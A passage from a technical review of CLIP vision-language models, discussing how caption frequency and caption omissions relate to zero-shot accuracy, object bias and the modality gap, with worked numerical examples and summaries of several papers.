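|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. Of the four concepts, counting was the most frequent and the only one CLIP recognised well above chance. Across 32 OpenCLIP models trained with different amounts of data and compute, larger scale did not improve the spatial or temporal scores.

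Four types of question are too few to establish that frequency is the cause, and the types differ in other ways. The counting images came from LAION, so they may have been in the models' training data. Kamath and colleagues also point out that some concepts are harder to learn than others from the same number of examples. For example, black shoes and a black horse share a colour, but scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look little alike.

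In a separate experiment, Kamath and colleagues isolated the mention rate by asking people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the COCO dataset's instructions, 8 captions described a spatial relation, 2 used a negation and 2 referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 14, 52 and 44. Evidently, people can describe such content but tend to omit it unless asked.

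### A case study of 146 concepts

Cai and colleagues compared caption frequency with accuracy across a wider range of concepts. They used two OpenCLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, both trained on LAION-400M. Their list has 146 concepts in 15 groups: animals, clothing, colours, food, objects, human roles, scenes, vehicles, weather, texture, camera viewpoint, emotion, post-processing (such as "sepia"), moral traits (such as "corrupt") and stereotypes (such as "gangster look").

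For each concept they counted the captions that contained its name or a related expression, and averaged the percentages within each group. They call the result the coverage rate; it is an average caption frequency. They then searched Flickr for each concept name, downloaded up to 200 images and removed irrelevant ones by hand. The paper states the coverage of four groups as numbers:

| Group | Average coverage | Equivalent in 400 million captions | Test images per concept |
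|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2.16% | 8.6 million | 82–130 |
| Objects | 1.63% | 6.5 million | 90–120 |
| Post-processing | 0.0118% | 47,000 | 22–33 |
| Stereotypes | 0.0003% | 1,200 | 13–21 |

Object bias is the tendency of CLIP similarities to depend more on objects than on their attributes. Word frequency does not explain this bias, and the average colour is in fact mentioned in more captions than the average object.

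Each group was a separate classification task with eight to ten options. The prompts were just the concept names, so a model chose, for example, whether a picture was closest to "tired", "bored" or "shy". The team scored each concept by F1, which is high only if the model finds most images of the concept and rarely applies the name to other images. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over a group's concepts, so a concept with 15 images counts as much as one with 100.

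Both models generally scored higher on groups of concepts that captions mention often. They did better on animals and objects than on moral traits and emotions. Tables comparing the ViT-B/32 model's predicted labels with the assigned ones show mostly correct answers in the high-scoring groups and more confusion between options in several of the rarely mentioned groups.

### Whether coverage explains the scores

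CLIP fails on emotions and traits, which captions seldom mention, but the comparison does not show that the lack of mentions causes the failures. The groups also differ in many other ways, and the revised version of the paper calls the comparison descriptive.

Some labels are hard to assign from an image because nothing visible separates them, as with "immoral" and "corrupt". Several labels can also fit the same picture. A photo may be both "saturated" and "heavily edited", but the scoring accepts only the label used in the Flickr search. More training captions would not help with either kind of error. Small samples also make some scores sensitive to single mistakes. "Deserving" has 15 test images, so one more mistake lowers the share that the model labels correctly by almost 7 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for "dog", which has 124 images.

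Bare names may also suit some groups of concepts better than others. "Giraffe" is a plausible caption for a photograph of a giraffe, but few people would caption a portrait "focused", which could also describe the lens. If captions rarely contain a word, the text encoder has few examples to learn it from. The model could then fail on "bokeh", a blurred background, even if its image embedding records the blur. A linear probe could distinguish this failure from one where the image embedding lacks the information, but the case study reports only zero-shot scores.

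Coverage differs from the quantity in the theorem. Stereotype labels may be rare in captions because few pictures fit them, because people avoid the words, or both. Cai and colleagues say that estimating selection bias would require knowing which images show each concept.

To test the effect of omission directly, researchers would need to keep the training images fixed and edit only the captions. For instance, they could raise the mention rate of a texture from nearly zero to one half, retrain the model, and test it on images that annotators had labelled without seeing any captions. Further runs could hold the mention rate constant and remove some of the images that show the texture. Zero-shot tests with several prompts, together with linear probes, would show whether the image encoder or the text encoder had changed. The template-caption experiments in the same paper follow the first part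 of this plan, but they use images with a few known factors instead of web data.

### Frequency and zero-shot accuracy

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made the most extensive measurements of concept frequency in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They asked whether CLIP's success on supposedly new tasks depends on how often the tasks' concepts appeared in its training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly classes and nouns, such as "tench" (a fish), but also some actions, such as "brushing teeth".

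They counted each concept in three ways. For captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by word. For images, they ran RAM++, a network that tags pictures with any concept from a given list. The main analysis uses the third count, matched frequency, which is the number of image-caption pairs in which these methods found the concept in both the image and the caption.

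Matched frequency still combines how many images show a concept with how often people name it when it appears. Dividing the matched count by the number of images tagged with the concept would estimate the second quantity, subject to the tagger's mistakes. Udandarao and colleagues did not relate accuracy to that ratio.

They tested ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, from the 3 million pairs of CC-3M to the 400 million of LAION-400M, on 17 classification and 2 retrieval datasets. Average accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

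$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same *b* points. If *b* were 10, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take 9,000 more examples. This is the "exponential data" in the paper's title. The relation also held for three ways of writing the prompts, and when frequency was counted only in captions or only in images. Twenty-four models that generate images from text followed a similar trend.

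Frequent concepts might score well only because the training set contains near copies of their test images. To check this, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair subset of LAION and tested a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line relation remained. It also appeared in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

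These checks do not rule out every alternative explanation. Rare concepts are often species that closely resemble their relatives and would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. Their rarity may therefore cause only part of the difficulty in recognising them.

The same counts show that more than two thirds of the concepts are rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concept frequencies in different datasets correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets' makers collected and filtered the data differently. The caption and image shared none of the listed concepts in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs with the users' own text.

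Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of 130,000 images, called *Let It Wag!*, from the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower on this set than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports wider gaps for ViT-B/16 models. OpenAI's CLIP scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on *Let It Wag!*. MetaCLIP, whose training set caps the number of pairs for each of its listed concepts, scored 70.8% and 46.5%.

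### Changing the frequencies and retraining

If the straight-line relation is causal, a more even training set should help. A common concept would lose as many points from having its examples halved as a rare concept would gain from having its examples doubled. Halving the examples of one concept with a million images would free enough training steps to double the examples of 500 concepts with a thousand images each.

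Liang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They sorted training images into clusters of similar pictures, such as tennis or the sea, and changed how many images each cluster contributes per pass through the data. A cluster of original size $c_i$ contributes

$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\,T$$

images, where *T* is the total for the pass. With α = 1 the original proportions stay as they are, and with α = 0 every cluster contributes equally. At α = 0.2, a cluster that was a thousand times as large as another contributes only about four times as many images. Small clusters reach their quota by repeating images.

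All models in the comparison trained on the same number of samples. At α = 1, accuracy was 13.4% on *Let It Wag!* and 33.8% on ImageNet. It was 20.2% and 39.2% at α = 0.2, and 19.5% and 38.5% at α = 0. Exaggerating the imbalance with α = 2 lowered it to 5.1% and 19.4%. In longer runs, where each pass drew a new half of the data, rebalancing raised accuracy from 36.2% to 46.5% on *Let It Wag!* and from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet.

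A model trained on a fixed random half of the data scored 50.7% on a set of 200 bird species and 83.7% on car models. The rebalanced model scored 65.2% on the birds but 74.7% on the cars, perhaps because cars fill some of the large clusters that the method shrinks.

This experiment is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across concepts, because it changes the training proportions while keeping the test images and labels the same. It varies the number of pairs of a certain kind but doesn't change any image's caption, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if people mentioned more of what they see.

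### Concepts in company

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether the frequency of single concepts is enough to predict performance on images with several. They selected retrieval examples whose objects had each appeared in training, but never all together. A model succeeded if the right item was among its ten best matches. The success rate rose with the geometric mean of the objects' individual frequencies, so a single rare object lowered the success rate for the whole combination. For the best models, the trend flattened as they approached perfect scores.

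By contrast, Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that a common object is harder to recognise when it is pictured with something it rarely appears with. For pairs of words, they calculated pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words share a LAION-400M caption and how often their separate frequencies predict they would. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet class together with another object. For a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, accuracy on the class correlated with the pair's pointwise mutual information at *r* = 0.97. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest values than for the 5% with the lowest.

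An image generator may draw unusual pairs less well, which would exaggerate the effect. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Ranking among the ten best matches can require only rough information about which objects are present. Classification requires the right class to score higher than 999 others, and an unexpected object can change the result when the scores are close. A concept's frequency therefore predicts average performance, but performance also depends on what usually appears with the concept.

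### Why CLIP copes with rare classes better than a classifier

Although CLIP does worse on rare concepts, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that unbalanced data harms it less than it harms an ordinary classifier. They ranked ImageNet classes by their frequency in the training captions and compared this ranking with each class's accuracy. The correlation was weaker for CLIP models than for classifiers trained with class labels, and it weakened further with more data. How often CLIP predicted a class was only weakly related to the class's frequency, whereas the classifiers favoured common classes.

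To find out why, the team trained small models from scratch, using the same ResNet-50 image network for CLIP and the classifier. One dataset consisted of about 450,000 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. Richer text improved CLIP's accuracy and made it less dependent on class frequency. But it could not be the whole explanation, because CLIP's predictions still favoured common classes less than the classifier's did when the team replaced the text with templates such as "a photo of a" plus the class name.

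The remaining difference came from how many wrong classes each model compares an image with during training. A classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step, whereas a CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs covered only about 600. When the team limited the classifier to a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of CLIP trained on the formulaic captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

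Wen and colleagues suggest that this works because a rare class does not have to compete with every common class at once. Training on an image of a rare dog breed then pushes its embedding away from only a few other classes, so the common ones cannot dominate each update. So the feature of the loss that lets CLIP ignore distinctions absent from a batch also seems to protect rare classes.

Other experiments used LAIONet, a set of 3.26 million LAION pairs that match ImageNet classes. Its extreme class imbalance made models more biased, so web data is not helpful in itself. More varied images within each class reduced the bias, and more data improved accuracy and robustness to imbalance. CLIP also benefited from pairs about concepts outside the test, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot use.

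The protection has limits, because CLIP trained from scratch also failed on classes that were cut to one training image or none. It did much better with a frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned the class names from other data. A classifier could match this result if it used the same text embeddings and chose from random subsets of classes.

### How both findings can hold

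Udandarao and colleagues report that accuracy rises steadily with concept frequency, while Wen and colleagues report only a weak correlation. The results differ partly because Udandarao and colleagues average over many concepts of similar frequency before plotting the trend, whereas Wen and colleagues compare individual classes.

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that concepts with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples have average accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%, with a standard deviation of 25 points within each group. The averages rise in a straight line with log frequency, but across individual concepts the correlation between accuracy and log frequency is only about 0.31, so frequency accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

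Wen and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes by how often captions mention them. CLIP models were less accurate on average for the rarer classes, but accuracy varied widely among classes of similar frequency. In YFCC-15M, 29 ImageNet classes had fewer than ten matching captions, yet a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. It recognised 72% of potter's wheels, which had one matching caption, and 48% of Kuvasz dogs, which had none. The word search used to match captions to classes may have missed some captions.

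How much CLIP depends on a concept's frequency also varies with the concepts tested. ImageNet covers mostly everyday objects and animals, while the 4,029 concepts come from many specialised tests. Wen and colleagues found that even large models remained more dependent on frequency for bird species, flowers and satellite images. Their main claim is only that CLIP is less sensitive to imbalance than a classifier, so it could still need a great deal of data for each further gain.

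For large models on ImageNet, the remaining errors have less to do with how rare a concept is. Models trained on at least 400 million image-caption pairs could distinguish the classes they failed on from most others, and confused them mainly with their closest neighbours. Some of these neighbours have nearly the same name, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and training on more captions will not help a model determine which of the two labels ImageNet gives a photograph.

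## Why CLIP favours objects and separates images from texts

The embeddings of most CLIP models show an object bias and a modality gap. Because of the object bias, a red car is embedded closer to a blue car than to a red chair. The modality gap is the separation of images and texts into different regions of the embedding space. Two unrelated photographs therefore typically have a higher cosine similarity than a photograph and its own caption.

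*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes both patterns to information imbalance, meaning that a caption contains much less information than its image. The imbalance arises mainly because captions leave things out, which Cai and colleagues call selection bias.

### Measuring object bias

Low accuracy on attributes does not establish object bias, because naming an attribute may simply be harder than naming an object. Schrodi and colleagues therefore measure the bias from the similarities between images. Their measure, Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD), is

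$$\text{MOAD}=\frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(s_o^{+}-s_o^{-}\right)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(s_a^{+}-s_a^{-}\right)$$

For each object *o* in a list *O*, $s_o^{+}$ is the average cosine similarity between two images that both show the object, and $s_o^{-}$ is the average similarity between an image that shows it and one that does not. The second sum is the same calculation for a list *A* of attributes. A positive MOAD means that sharing an object raises similarity more than sharing an attribute does. The same formula works for texts.

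In the earlier example of cars and chairs, one model gave a red car the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a blue car (0.8, −0.6), a red chair (−0.8, 0.6) and a blue chair (−0.8, −0.6). The two cars have a similarity of 0.28, while a car and a chair have an average similarity of −0.64, so the difference for objects is 0.92. The two red things have a similarity of −0.28, while a red thing and a blue thing have an average similarity of −0.36, so the difference for colours is only 0.08. MOAD is half of 0.92 − 0.08, or 0.42. Yet the second entry of the embedding separates red from blue perfectly, so a model can have a strong object bias and still record colour.

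Schrodi and colleagues found the same independence in released models. They took 112 models from OpenCLIP's collection, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP, and kept 98 after removing fine-tuned, redundant and very weak ones. Most had a positive MOAD. Models trained on more than 140 million pairs tended to have less object bias than models trained on fewer. But a model's MOAD had no clear relation to its accuracy at choosing the right adjective for a photograph. Accuracy on attributes rose with accuracy on objects instead.

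The attribute tests are crude. MIT-States, for example, counts only one of 115 adjectives as correct for each image, even when several fit. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 chose the expected adjective for 19% of the images and the expected object for 45%. Scores like these could hide a weak relation between object bias and attribute accuracy.

### Why the mention rate matters more than the word count

Schrodi and colleagues found that captions in LAION-2B name attributes more often than objects, so word frequency cannot explain object bias there. They propose that the bias arises because captions are more likely to mention an object that is present in the image than an attribute that is present.

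A small calculation shows why this rate should matter. Suppose every caption of a black dog says "dog", but only one in five adds "black". Suppose also that the embedding has one axis for dogs and one for the colour black, so that "a dog" is (1, 0) and "a black dog" is (0.71, 0.71). The image embedding with the highest average similarity to these captions is (0.99, 0.15). If every caption included "black", it would be (0.71, 0.71). The image encoder must produce an embedding without access to the caption, so it maximises average similarity by giving most weight to what nearly every caption mentions. The text encoder doesn't have this uncertainty, because its input is the caption itself.

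To test the idea, the team built a dataset of handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Captions list properties in random order, such as "5, large, yellow, no swelling". The team trained five small CLIP models, each on captions that always included one particular factor and another picked at random. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always included, whether or not that factor was the digit. The bias was stronger in the image encoder, which is consistent with the calculation.

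Another set of runs separated the mention rate from the word count. Every caption gave the digit, and the team varied how often captions gave the attributes. The table shows the case of size, with MOAD for image embeddings of 12 dimensions:

| Captions containing a given digit, such as "7" | Captions containing "large" | Captions that give the size at all | MOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.41 |
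| 10% | 23% | 47% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 37% | 73% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.14 |

In the last row "large" is five times as common as "7", and the model still favours digits. The bias shrinks as the mention rates become more equal, but some remains even when every caption mentions every factor, possibly because there are ten digits and only two sizes. Recognising the digit can lower the loss by up to log 10 (2.3), compared with log 2 (0.69) for the size. The mention rate explains much of the bias in this dataset, but probably not all of it.

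### Measuring the modality gap

The simplest measure of the modality gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\text{L2M}=\left\lVert\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\right\rVert$$

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a distance of 0.82, out of a maximum of 2, for OpenAI's CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO.

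L2M ignores which image belongs to which text, and it takes no account of how widely each set of embeddings spreads. Schrodi and colleagues therefore propose the relative modality gap (RMG):

$$\text{RMG}=\frac{D_{\text{pair}}}{D_{\text{within}}+D_{\text{pair}}}$$

$D_{\text{pair}}$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption. $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two different images or two different texts, with image pairs and text pairs weighted equally. The distance between two embeddings is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which runs from 0 to 1.

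Four arrangements of two image-caption pairs show how the measures differ. The last column gives the similarity of an image to its own caption minus its similarity to the other caption.

| Arrangement | Images | Their captions | L2M | RMG | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Separated | (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
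| Crowded | (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Swapped | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, −1), (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |

In the swapped arrangement, every image is at the same point as the wrong caption, and only RMG detects this. The model still matches both pairs correctly in the separated arrangement, despite a large gap.

### How incomplete captions widen the gap

Schrodi and colleagues begin their explanation with a limit on alignment, the similarity between an image and its own caption. Captions omit details, so one image can have many possible captions, and a single image embedding cannot coincide with all of their embeddings. In the black dog example, the best image embedding has an average similarity of 0.95 to its captions, and the limit would be lower with many optional details. Once training has brought true pairs as close as it can, it can reduce the loss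 further only by making images less similar to the wrong captions. Schrodi and colleagues infer that this pushes images and texts apart as groups, because CLIP's loss compares images only with texts.

The argument doesn't fully support this last step. Subtracting the same amount from every image-text similarity leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on how much better the right caption scores than the others. The separated and crowded arrangements in the table have the same loss at any temperature, though only one has a gap. Incomplete captions should instead make the model less confident. If an image could plausibly have several of the captions in a batch, the model should divide its probability among them, which requires smaller differences between their scores.

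A model can reduce these differences by lowering the logit scale *t* or by rearranging its embeddings, for example by opening a gap between images and texts. Every embedding has length 1, so a larger coordinate shared by all images leaves less length for the coordinates that tell them apart. In the table, separation reduces the difference between the right and wrong captions from 2 to 1.28. Schrodi and colleagues note that *t* affects all pairs alike, while changes to the embeddings can adjust the confidence for each image separately.

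They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of a CLIP model on captions cut to a quarter of their length, one with an adjustable temperature *t* and one with *t* fixed. Both reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the copy with fixed *t* developed a much larger gap. This supports the view that the gap can substitute for a change in temperature.

Their attempt to show that the lowest possible loss requires a gap is less convincing. They placed two images and two texts on a circle, with each image paired with its usual text twice as often as with the other. A search in steps of 6 degrees found the lowest loss at positions with a gap, where the usual text scores 0.692 higher than the other, close to the ideal value of log 2, or 0.693. But the ideal value can also be reached without a gap, if each image coincides with its usual text and the two pairs lie 72.1 degrees apart. The search could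 not test this arrangement because 72.1 is not a multiple of 6.

The caption experiments are stronger evidence than the proposed mechanism. They kept the images in the digit dataset fixed and raised the number of attributes in each caption from one to five. The gap and the object bias shrank, and accuracy rose. With all five attributes, training closed a gap that had been large at the start.

For a test on web data, they trained three ResNet-50 CLIP models on CC12M. One saw full captions, one saw the first or second half of each, and one saw a random quarter made up of consecutive words. Fuller captions led to a smaller gap between images and texts and to better retrieval. But cutting a caption can remove the main object and leave an ungrammatical fragment, so these runs changed more than the amount of detail. They also didn't test object bias, so the causal evidence on it comes only from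 the digit experiment.

Models trained on CommonPool, a collection researchers use to compare filtering methods, provide similar evidence. Every filter that removed poorly matched pairs narrowed the gap. In the version with up to 1.28 billion pairs, for instance, filtering with CLIP scores reduced RMG on COCO from 0.603 to 0.544.

### Initialisation and temperature

Liang and colleagues traced the gap between image and text embeddings partly to how the encoders behave before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained ResNet, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, even when the inputs were random noise. Twenty-five random initialisations of the same model gave 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders therefore start in different regions, whatever data they receive.

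In one experiment, both initialisation and training contributed to the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Rotating the text embeddings of an untrained model reduced the distance between the image and text means to 0.04, but training on COCO at a fixed temperature of 0.01 increased it to 0.75. Without the rotation, training increased the distance from 1.19 to 1.30.

Temperature also affects whether closing the gap lowers the loss. When Liang and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings of OpenAI's CLIP towards each other, the loss rose at the model's own temperature of 0.01 but fell at higher temperatures. A simulation with six pairs on a sphere reproduced this pattern only when some images lay closer to another image's text than to their own. Such mismatches are common when captions are vague, so the simulation fits the information-imbalance account.

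*It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) argues that contrastive training causes the gap even under ideal conditions. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the paper's experiment with two image encoders instead of an image encoder and a text encoder. Both started from the same weights and received the same 2,048 images. After 1,200 passes through the data, the distance between the means of their embeddings was 0.058. When one encoder received randomly cropped images half the time, the distance was 0.265. Contrastive training therefore leaves a small gap even when both encoders receive the same information, but removing information from one encoder's images made the gap several times larger.

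Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, dispute that the data are responsible. They also gave two image encoders identical starting weights, then trained them on differently rotated, cropped and noisy versions of the same handwritten digits. At low temperature, the two encoders' embeddings separated almost immediately. Neither encoder received systematically poorer inputs, so a gap can appear without one encoder's inputs carrying less information. But the two versions of each digit still differed, so the experiment does not show that a large gap would appear if they matched perfectly. All these groups' results are compatible if the gap grows when matching is imperfect and the temperature is low.

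In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that the gap disappears at the minimum of the loss if the encoders can place embeddings anywhere, or if each set of embeddings lies in a cone that spans all dimensions. If images and texts instead lie in two different hyperplanes, the gap at the minimum equals the smallest angle between the hyperplanes. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, the failure of embeddings to use every dimension, and they found unused dimensions in a ViT-B/32 model. The theorem assumes that the embeddings lie in hyperplanes, so it doesn't explain why training puts them there.

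### Gap size and accuracy

Across the 98 released models, those with larger gaps tended to be slightly more accurate. Larger models tend to have both larger gaps and higher accuracy, so this correlation does not mean that the gap helps. Suppose two small models have gaps of 0.50 and 0.55 and accuracies of 42% and 40%, while two large ones have gaps of 0.60 and 0.65 and accuracies of 62% and 60%. Accuracy rises with the gap across all four models, but falls with it among models of the same size.

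To control for one such factor, Schrodi and colleagues compared only models trained on the same dataset. Five datasets had enough models, and two tests on each group gave ten correlations between RMG and performance. Seven were negative, as they would be if a smaller gap were better. Only three of the ten were statistically significant, two negative and one positive, and the positive one came from ten models trained on DataComp-1B and tested on ImageNet. With only 7 to 20 models per dataset, these comparisons remove the reason to think that a large gap is useful but show little beyond that.

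### Why removing the gap afterwards seldom helps

In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, most of the 512 dimensions have nearly the same average for images as for texts, but a few differ greatly. Schrodi and colleagues found that two dimensions were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) found that a single direction, which may combine several dimensions, accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means across 23 combinations of model and dataset.

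So few dimensions can be enough because a coordinate with one value for all images and another for all texts adds the same amount to every image-text similarity. In the separated arrangement, the first coordinate adds −0.36 to the similarity of every pair, whether or not the image and text match. The ranking of captions therefore stays the same, and the remaining dimensions can encode content.

In a real model, the coordinates that separate images from texts also vary among images and among texts, so deleting them changes the rankings. When Schrodi and colleagues set the most separating dimensions to zero and rescaled the embeddings to length 1, the gap closed, but accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered as they removed more dimensions. In their example, the image embedding is (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), the matching text is (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong text is (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45).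 The image's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the matching text and 0.975 with the wrong one. Without the first entry, these become 0.82 and 0.92, so the wrong text ranks higher, because cosine similarity ignores length and the small remaining entries now determine it.

Moving all images towards the texts by a fixed amount avoids deletion, but it cannot make the two sets of embeddings coincide, because images and texts arrange the same classes differently. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each class and ranked the other classes by closeness, separately for images and texts. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on three sets of 100 ImageNet classes, the two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs, as random rankings would.

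A fixed shift can also favour some classes over others. Let *v* be the direction of the gap and *b* the average image coordinate along it. For a class text $y_c$, subtracting *b* times *v* from an image embedding *x* gives the score

$$(x-b\,v)\cdot y_c=x\cdot y_c-b\,(v\cdot y_c)$$

The last term differs between classes because their texts have different coordinates along *v*. Sharma and Saxena found that this subtraction changed 27% of predictions. It corrected wrong predictions for 5.8% of the images and made correct predictions wrong for 7.8%, so average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%.

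Other ways of removing the gap gave different results. Subtracting the full average image embedding from every image embedding, and the full average text embedding from every text embedding, raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points but slightly lowered retrieval scores. Removal is most useful for searching a mixed collection of images and texts, where the gap causes results to be ranked by type before relevance. Every method that Sharma and Saxena tried improved such searches.

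Changing the gap during training lets the encoders adapt. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO with a loss that also compared images with images and texts with texts. The gap shrank, retrieval stayed about the same, and zero-shot accuracy was higher on four classification datasets than after ordinary fine-tuning. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) likewise reports that learned corrections preserved or improved zero-shot accuracy, while a simple shift eventually lowered it.

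### Whether distances between images are reliable

CLIP's loss never compares two images directly. Some researchers have concluded from this that CLIP's similarities between images are poorly calibrated, a claim known as the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis. The claim matters for using CLIP to find similar images or to group them without text.

In the theoretical argument for the hypothesis, two photographs have the same similarity to the text "cat". Their embeddings lie on a circle around the text's embedding, and could be side by side or on opposite sides of the circle. If the loss controls only their distance to the text, their distance to each other is arbitrary.

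The main evidence comes from searches with CLIP. On a simple collection of cat and dog photographs, a text query to OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gives an average precision of 99.3, but an image query gives 87.1. Mistretta and colleagues improved searches with image queries by converting the query image into an artificial word and comparing that word's text embedding with the other images. For ViT-L/14, this raised the mean precision across 13 datasets from 53.7 to 57.0.

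Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the circle disappears once there is more than one text. Let an image embedding *x* have *d* entries, and stack the embeddings of *d* texts as the rows of a matrix *Y*. The image's similarities to the texts are *s* = *Yx*. If no row is a combination of the others, the matrix has an inverse, and

$$x=Y^{-1}s$$

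For example, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "outdoors" be (0, 1). If two photographs each have a similarity of 0.6 to "cat", each could be (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). Their similarities to "outdoors" determine which vector each photograph has, and therefore how similar the photographs are to each other. With enough texts, image-text similarities determine all image-image similarities.

This reply works only if the texts span every dimension in which the images differ. In the example of cars and chairs, the captions lay on a single line, so two models with identical image-text scores could give the red and the blue car different similarities, 1 in one model and 0.28 in the other. The unused dimensions that Yi and colleagues found suggest that something similar may occur in CLIP. Errors are also possible in a dimension that texts use only slightly, because a large change in the image along it barely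 changes the image's similarities to texts. The argument therefore shows that image distances are not completely free, but they can still be poorly calibrated for properties that captions rarely mention.

Herzog and Wang repeated the search for cats and dogs with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders trained only on images. These scored 81.8 and 84.3, below CLIP's 87.1. A query photograph doesn't indicate that only the animal counts, so a cat on a sofa can reasonably match a dog on a sofa. Given 16 labelled examples per class, CLIP classified 99.7% of the photographs correctly.

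They also classified images from 11 datasets by the nearest class average, using no text at all:

| Model | Training compares | Accuracy with 1 example per class | Accuracy with 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | images with texts | 43.4% | 73.5% |
| SigLIP | images with texts | 57.3% | 82.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | images with texts and images with images | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| DINOv2 | images with images | 59.6% | 78.2% |

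SigLIP nearly matched SigLIP 2 and beat DINOv2 with 16 examples. The models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. But it shows that training only on image-text pairs can produce image embeddings that can be usefully compared with one another.

Unlike Mistretta and colleagues, Herzog and Wang argue that the artificial words succeed because reducing an image to a word discards everything but its main subject, which is usually what the test labels describe. To check this, they kept only the directions in which the embeddings of ImageNet class names vary most. This projection raised ViT-L/14's average precision from 53.7 to 61.3, more than the artificial words did. It helped SigLIP 2 as much as SigLIP, although SigLIP 2 had trained on image comparisons. The projection reduced precision by 2.3 points for finding driving scenes with the same weather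 and by 1.0 point for finding scenes at the same time of day.

One result fits their view less well. On two standard tests of finding the same landmark, DINOv3 scored 91.4 and 93.5, while CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 57.1 and 77.8. Herzog and Wang attribute DINOv3's strength to the tests' clear definition of a correct match. But a clear task should also help CLIP, so its image embeddings may lack detail that identifies a particular building. Differences in training data could also explain the gap. Herzog and Wang say that the evidence offered for misalignment has other explanations, but that their experiments do not strictly disprove it.

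### Features shared by images and texts

If images and texts occupy separate regions, it is unclear how much of their content CLIP represents in the same way. Researchers can check this with sparse autoencoders, but the results depend on how the autoencoders are trained. Most features in Papadimitriou and colleagues' autoencoders responded only to images or only to texts.

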